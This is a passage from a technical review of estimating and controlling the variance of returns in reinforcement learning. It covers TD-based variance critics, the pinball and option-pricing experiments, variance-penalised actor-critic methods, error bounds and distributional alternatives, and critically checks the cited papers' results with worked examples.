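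Later work has tended to correct the variance estimate at the end. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) learns J and M in a table and clips M̃ − J̃² to the range from 0 to H²/4, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return and H²/4 is the largest variance a variable between 0 and H can have. Methods that learn the whole distribution of the return have a similar problem. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) notes that a linear fit may assign negative probabilities. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) therefore ends by projecting the fit onto the valid distributions, and proves that this step does not move it further from the true distribution.

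### The pinball maze

The main experiment of 2013 used the pinball domain, a two-dimensional maze in which a player steers a ball around obstacles to a target by pushing it in one of four directions at each step. The state consists of the ball's two coordinates and two velocities. The ball has momentum, bounces off the sharp-edged obstacles and loses a little speed to drag. Tamar and colleagues added random noise to its velocity. They first trained a near-optimal policy with a reward of −1 per step until the ball reached the target, and then estimated how the total reward varied under that policy.

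LSTD(λ) used 3,000 trajectories from random starting states, λ = 0.9, and a grid of 50 × 50 tiles over the two coordinates. For comparison, Tamar and colleagues ran 500 simulations from each of 2,500 points, 1,250,000 trajectories in all, and computed the standard deviation at each point. They printed the two maps side by side but reported no numerical measure of the difference.

The maps do show why V might be useful to know. The expected return was roughly linear in the distance to the target, but the standard deviation was not, and in places it fell as the distance grew. An area at the top of the maze, just before the first turn, was riskier than the point farthest from the target.

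The ratio between the two budgets, about 417 to 1, does not measure how much TD learning reduces the simulation needed. Tamar and colleagues did not report a Monte Carlo map made with fewer simulations. Their Monte Carlo method also used each trajectory only for the point where it started, while LSTD used it for every tile that the ball crossed. Pooling the observed totals from all visits to a tile would have shared the data in the same way without any TD equation. The regression method does this with tile features, but the 2013 paper did not include it.

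The tiles also ignored velocity, so each estimate combined fast and slow balls in the same place, and differences in their expected returns could appear as variance. Because λ was 0.9 and every step had a reward, the tiles did not guarantee non-negative variance estimates.

### The put option

The option-pricing test of 2016 did include numerical errors. An American put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed strike price K at any time up to a maturity date. Exercising it at price x pays max(0, K − x) and ends the episode, while holding it pays nothing. Tamar and colleagues used a horizon of 20 steps and set K equal to the initial price. At each step the price rose or fell by a fixed factor. The policy, which they had learned beforehand, exercised the option whenever the price fell below a boundary that rose over time.

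The price model and the features resemble those in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013). There, radial features (smooth bumps centred on points in the price–time plane) worked much better than an earlier set that treated price and time separately. The 2016 tests used 77 radial features or 600 non-overlapping tiles.

The Monte Carlo reference values took 3,230,000 trajectories in all, from 323 points where the policy holds the option. The resulting map of the standard deviation has sharp ridges where one or two price moves can cross the exercise boundary. These ridges separate states with similar expected profits but very different risks.

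The first test compared LSTD(0) with plain Monte Carlo for budgets of up to about 12,000 trajectories, with each run repeated 20 times. With small budgets, LSTD had a much lower root-mean-square error in the standard deviation. Monte Carlo gave no estimate with 323 trajectories or fewer, because that is at most one run per point. With 2,000 trajectories it had about six runs per point, and a standard deviation estimated from six runs is typically off by about 30%, even for normally distributed returns. With the same 2,000 trajectories, LSTD(0.3) with radial features produced a map that showed the main ridges, though smoothed. LSTD's error stopped falling at a level set by the features, whereas Monte Carlo had no such limit.

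As in the maze, this test gives the TD method two advantages at once, because plain Monte Carlo shares nothing between states. The second test separated them by comparing LSTD(λ), for λ = 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, with the regression method on about 1,000 to 100,000 trajectories. All of them used the tile features, so regression lacked only the estimates at later states. Tamar and colleagues found that the TD methods did better when data were scarce, and that changing λ traded bias against variance. This agrees with Boyan's account of ordinary TD learning, in which the target at λ = 1 is the observed total, which is unbiased but can be very noisy.

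Most of the improvement over plain Monte Carlo appears to have come from sharing data between states, with a smaller gain from TD itself. The errors in the second test, including those of regression, fit on an axis from about 0.016 to 0.05, while the axis of the plot against Monte Carlo extends to 0.18. This comparison is crude because it relies on axis ranges.

The option problem also doesn't test the hardest part of the method, which is the dependence of M on J through the cross term 2γr(x)E[J(x′)]. Holding pays nothing and exercising ends the episode, so either r(x) or the value of the next state is always zero, and so is the cross term. The equation for M becomes an ordinary Bellman equation with the squared payoff as its reward. Errors in J̃ therefore can't spread into M̃, although J̃² is still subtracted from M̃ to get the variance.

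For the value function, LSTD(λ) was known to approach regression as λ approaches 1, and Tamar and colleagues took their results as a sign that the same holds for the variance. It holds in the option problem because the cross term is zero, but not in the example with states a, b₁ and b₂, where regression gives M̃(a) = 9 and LSTD(λ) approaches 7.

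## Later estimators, error bounds and risk-averse control, 2013 to 2026

The 2013 and 2016 methods evaluate a fixed policy. Reducing risk also requires changing the policy, which is harder to do for the variance than for the mean.

### Why improving one state can harm another

Standard dynamic programming improves a policy state by state, switching to a better action wherever it finds one. No state's expected return falls as a result. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, citing Sobel's 1982 paper, note that the variance lacks this monotonicity property.

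For example, suppose an episode starts with a fair coin toss that leads to state A or state B. B always pays 10, while A offers a choice between 10 and 12. Once the agent is in A, 12 is better because it is more money and just as certain. But choosing 12 in A makes the return from the start either 10 or 12, with mean 11 and variance 1, instead of a certain 10. If the aim is to maximise J − 2V, the score at the start drops from 10 to 9.

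The right choice in A therefore depends on what happens in B, even though the process never visits both in the same episode. Since mean-variance optimisation is NP-hard, later methods look only for a local optimum, as the 2012 method did. They describe the policy by a list of parameters θ and move θ step by step along an estimated gradient. Most are actor-critic algorithms, in which a critic evaluates the policy while an actor changes it.

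### The gradient of the second moment

Since V = M − J², the gradient of the variance at the starting state is ∇M(x₀) − 2J(x₀)∇J(x₀). Let π(u|x) be the probability of action u in state x, and let J(x,u) and M(x,u) be the mean and second moment of the return after that action. Differentiating the recursion for M gives

∇M(x) = Σᵤ ∇π(u|x) M(x,u) + 2γ r(x) E[∇J(x′)] + γ² E[∇M(x′)]

This is a Bellman equation for ∇M, but the term in place of the reward contains ∇J(x′), so solving it along an episode requires the gradient of J at every later state, not only at the start. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh point out a second difficulty, which is that a state reached after t steps has weight γᵗ in the gradient of J and γ²ᵗ in the gradient of M, so the two gradients need differently weighted samples.

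Tamar and Mannor (2013), in *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms*, got rid of ∇J(x′) for episodes without discounting. Their proof inserts the known formula for ∇J and changes the order of summation, but there is a shorter way to see the result. Before step t, the process has already collected some amount Rₜ, and the total will be Rₜ + Bₜ. The square of the total is Rₜ² + 2RₜBₜ + Bₜ², and the action at step t can affect only the last two terms. Hence

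∇M(x₀) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(uₜ|xₜ) · ( M(xₜ,uₜ) + 2Rₜ J(xₜ,uₜ) ) ]

If Rₜ = 10, an action that raises the expected remaining reward by 1 adds 20 to the expected square through the cross term. Given J(x,u) and M(x,u), one simulated episode is enough to estimate ∇M(x₀) without bias.

In a large problem the critic only approximates these functions, and its errors would normally bias the gradient. Tamar and Mannor prevent this with compatible features, a technique already known for the mean, which requires the critic's features to include the components of ∇log π. The error of a least-squares fit is orthogonal to the features, so it then drops out of the gradient. The cross term needs a separate fit of J that weights each visit by the reward collected before it. The critic fits all these functions to the totals of complete episodes, without TD. If the critic learns much faster than the actor, the policy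 converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of J(x₀) − cV(x₀), where c is the penalty on variance.

The paper contains no experiments, and two details need correcting before the algorithm is implemented. The printed actor update reverses the signs of two terms and leaves out the factor Rₜ, although Proposition 8 gives the correct gradient. The separate fit also requires positive weights, and Tamar and Mannor propose adding a constant to the reward to ensure this. If episodes differ in length, adding the constant at every step adds a random amount to the total reward and so changes the variance. Adding it once, at the start of the episode, would avoid this.

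### Perturbing the policy at random

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh studied discounted processes and did without the gradient formula. They maximise J(x₀) under the condition that V(x₀) stays below a limit b. Their algorithm runs two policies, one with parameters θ and one with θ + pΔ, where p is a small number and each component of Δ is +1 or −1 at random. TD critics estimate J and M at the starting state for both policies. The estimated derivative of J with respect to parameter i is

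[ Ĵ(θ + pΔ) − Ĵ(θ) ] / (pΔᵢ)

and the formula for M has the same form. The numerator mixes the effects of all the parameters, but the effects of the others have random signs relative to Δᵢ and average out. Two evaluations are enough for any number of parameters, whereas varying the parameters one at a time takes two evaluations for each. A variant draws Δ from a normal distribution, and others use second derivatives as well.

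The algorithm also sets the penalty c, raising it while the estimated variance exceeds b and lowering it otherwise. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and c most slowly. In a simulation of traffic lights, where the cost was the number of vehicles in the system, the risk-sensitive algorithms had a higher average cost but a lower variance than the risk-neutral ones.

Tamar and Mannor objected that this approach needs two runs for every gradient estimate and that it optimises the critic's approximation of the objective, which may be inaccurate if the features are poor. Dividing by p makes the second problem worse. With p = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the two evaluations becomes an error of 10 in the derivative.

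The argument with Rₜ carries over to discounted problems, although Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh hold that the need for ∇J at every state rules out compatible features there. Sangadi and colleagues likewise justify perturbation by the lack of a usable gradient formula. The discounted total is Rₜ + γᵗBₜ, where Rₜ is the discounted reward so far, and the factor in the gradient becomes γ²ᵗM(xₜ,uₜ) + 2γᵗRₜJ(xₜ,uₜ). A single run from x₀ supplies both weightings, so the learner does not have to perturb the policy, though it does have to keep track of t and Rₜ and occasionally restart from x₀.

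Changing the measure of risk can also avoid the troublesome term. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh also treat the variance of single rewards around their long-run average. The gradient of this variance does not have that term, and in this case they do use compatible features. But this variance is not V, as the example of alternating rewards showed.

### Learning the variance directly

The critics described so far learn M and subtract J² to get the variance V. In *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018) learn V directly. Like Sato and colleagues in 2001, they train a second TD learner with δ² as the reward and, for full returns, γ² as the discount factor. This again gives V = 2 in the one-state process. With a table and step sizes of at most 1, an estimate that starts at zero never becomes negative, because every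 target is a sum of non-negative terms.

They compared the two methods on the four-state chain from the previous section, where rewards are normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. They stored the estimates in a table and ran each setting 30 times. The variance they estimated was that of the λ-return (λ = 0.9), which mixes observed rewards with current estimates, rather than that of the full return.

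| Step size for J | Step size for V or M | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | Both methods behave similarly |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | The direct estimate rises smoothly; the indirect one first falls below zero |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Both overshoot, the indirect one by more |
| 0 (J fixed at its true values) | 0.001 | The indirect estimates vary more between runs |

In a further test that started from the true values, the indirect method had a larger mean squared error than the direct method at every ratio of step sizes except 1. The ratio had little effect on the direct method.

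The result with J fixed shows that lag in J is only part of the problem. The targets for M are also noisier. In the first state of this chain, with full undiscounted returns, the variance to be estimated is 4. The reward term r² + 2rJ(x′) has a standard deviation of about 8 there, compared with about 1.4 for δ².

These tests used tables, so they don't show what happens when features make J̃ inaccurate. The average of δ² is then γ²Var[J̃(x′)] plus the square of the average TD error. The second term can only raise the estimate, while the first may be too large or too small.

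Which method is less accurate depends on the kind of error. With γ = 0.9, a process that stays in one state forever and earns a reward of 1 at each step has J = 10, M = 100 and V = 0. If J̃ stays at 10.1, the equation for M gives 100.95, and the indirect estimate of the variance is −1.06. The TD error is only −0.01, so the direct estimate is about 0.0005. The direct method also gives exactly 0 in every state of the three-state chain from the previous section, where a straight line could represent J but not M.

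A jagged error in J̃ has the opposite effect. Suppose an episode always lasts 100 steps, with a reward of 1 at each step and no discounting, so the true variance is zero. If J̃ is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low, nearly every TD error is +2 or −2, and the squares add up to a direct estimate of 397 at the start. The indirect estimate from the same J̃ is −203 at the start and 197 one step later. These errors are smaller and largely cancel when averaged over neighbouring states.

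Sherstan and colleagues also prove a theorem for inaccurate values. If the squared error of J̃ and a covariance between δ and the error at the next state are both at most ε everywhere, the true variance satisfies the direct method's equation to within 3ε. This bounds only the one-step mismatch. For full returns, the mismatches can accumulate to an error of 3ε/(1 − γ²) in the variance estimate, which is about 151ε when γ = 0.99. The covariance condition also matters, because the covariance can shrink in proportion to the error in J̃ rather than to its square.

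The indirect method keeps its practical advantage in batch learning. Its equations are linear in both sets of weights, so LSTD can reduce the data to a few matrices of sums. The direct method needs δ² computed with the final J̃, which requires a second pass through the data or much larger sums. But once J̃ is fixed, δ² is an ordinary reward and the equation for V is also linear. The nonlinearity that deterred Tamar and colleagues in 2013 therefore does not prevent learning J first and V second.

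According to Sherstan and colleagues, White and White (2016) extended the indirect estimator to data gathered under a different policy, and used the estimated variance to adjust λ automatically during learning. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* that Jain and colleagues (2021) used the direct estimator as a second critic in an actor-critic algorithm.

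### How fast the critic and the actor learn

The 2013 proofs show convergence in the limit of infinitely many updates. Sangadi and colleagues bounded the error of the indirect TD critic after t updates with a constant step size. They assume that each update uses an independent sample from the process's long-run distribution, a simpler setting than learning from consecutive steps. Because a constant step size keeps the weights fluctuating around the TD fixed point, the algorithm averages them over the later part of the run, for example the second half. The average's mean squared distance from the fixed point falls in proportion to 1/t, and the influence of the initial weights decays exponentially.

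Sangadi and colleagues add regularization, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every update, so that the step size no longer depends on an unknown eigenvalue. If the regularization strength is 1/√N, where N is the number of averaged updates, the rate remains 1/t, and the step size depends only on N and on known bounds on the features and rewards.

However, both results require a positive constant μ, the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetrized update matrix (the average of the matrix and its transpose). In the continuing state with reward 1, γ = 0.9 and a single feature equal to 1, the update matrix has the rows (0.1, 0) and (−1.8, 0.19). Its eigenvalues are 0.1 and 0.19, so TD converges. But the symmetrized matrix has −0.9 in both off-diagonal places, so μ ≈ −0.76 and the theorem's upper limit on the step size is negative. In the supplement, Sangadi and colleagues derive μ > 0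 from the independence of the features, but that step fails in this example, which meets all their assumptions for the critic. Regularization does not help, since μ still appears in the bound.

When μ is negative, the ordinary distance to the fixed point can grow for a while. The 2013 contraction proof overcame this difficulty by giving more weight to errors in J.

Scaling down the rewards has the same effect, because it shrinks the cross term without changing the rest of the matrix. Dividing the reward by 10 in the example gives μ ≈ 0.044, so the theorem applies. Rescaling can therefore preserve the 1/t rate, but the right scale depends on the problem. For this state, the reward must be below about 0.15 when γ = 0.9 and below about 0.014 when γ = 0.99. Choosing the scale thus requires some of the knowledge that regularization was supposed to make unnecessary.

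For the actor, Sangadi and colleagues analyse random perturbation with a fixed penalty c. They run n policy updates and pick one of the resulting policies at random. The expected squared length of the objective's gradient at that policy is at most a constant divided by n^(1/4). They assume that the critic's features can represent J and M at the starting state exactly for every policy. The proof uses the critic's bound, so it also requires μ > 0.

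This rate is slow, since halving the bound takes 16 times as many policy updates. Each of the n updates involves two critic runs of n samples, so the total number of samples grows as n², and halving the bound takes 256 times as many. The paper gives the total number of samples needed for accuracy ε as order ε⁻⁴, but that is the number of policy updates. Counting the critic's samples gives order ε⁻⁸.

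### Penalties without a variance critic

In September 2026, Panda and colleagues dropped the variance critic and instead subtracted a penalty from each learned action value. Their algorithms compute this penalty by either random scaling or a bootstrap. Random scaling measures how much the learned value has varied around its running average during training. The bootstrap keeps ten copies of the value table, updates each copy on a random half of the transitions, and measures how much their values differ. A cap limits the penalty.

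They tested the algorithms in a 12 × 12 grid with a region where rewards are random but no worse on average than elsewhere, so a risk-neutral learner has no reason to avoid it. With random scaling, Q-learning reduced the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500, while the mean stayed at roughly 35 to 40. In a continuous version of the task, both kinds of penalty reduced the variance by 40–50% and were competitive with Jain and colleagues' two-critic algorithm.

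The second test concerned the production of superconducting wire. Panda and colleagues fitted a model to 58,240 sensor measurements and trained policies on the model. Random scaling lowered the standard deviation of the episode return from 6.78 to 2.52, but it also lowered the average critical current, the main measure of quality, by 6.3%. The researchers chose the noise in this simulation themselves instead of taking it from the factory, and made it increase near the limits of the heater settings and after abrupt changes. They recommend random scaling over the bootstrap for this kind of problem because the bootstrap reduced the standard deviation by only 44%. But the bootstrap started from 4.48, so it also ended at about 2.5, though with a penalty coefficient ten times as large. Both starting figures come from training without a penalty, where the algorithms should be equivalent, so the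 gap between them suggests considerable variation between runs.

A deeper problem is that neither penalty estimates V. Both measure how unsettled the learned values are, which is closer to the parametric variance that Mannor and colleagues studied in 2004. In the one-state process, with the shrinking step sizes that the convergence theorems assume, all ten copies would converge to a value of 2 and the bootstrap penalty would vanish, but V would still be 2. The substitute works in the grid because noisy rewards disturb the learned values and the returns in the same places.

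The convergence proofs require only a bounded penalty, so they would also hold for one unrelated to risk. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their policies need not match those from the true variance. Their Q-learning also improves the policy greedily at each state. In the coin-toss example, where A's payoffs are certain, it would settle on 12 once the values stopped changing, which would increase the variance at the start.

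Distributional methods, like that of Morimura and colleagues, instead learn the whole distribution of the return, so that users can choose a measure of risk afterwards. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives finite-sample error bounds for learning such distributions with features. But the way a distribution is represented can distort its variance. A common representation assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of possible totals. If the grid contains only 0 and 10, a return that is always 5 is represented as an even chance of 0 or 10, which has the right mean but a variance of 25 instead of zero. An accurate distribution at the start would reveal the harm done by taking 12 in A, but choosing actions by the distribution in A alone would still lead to 12.
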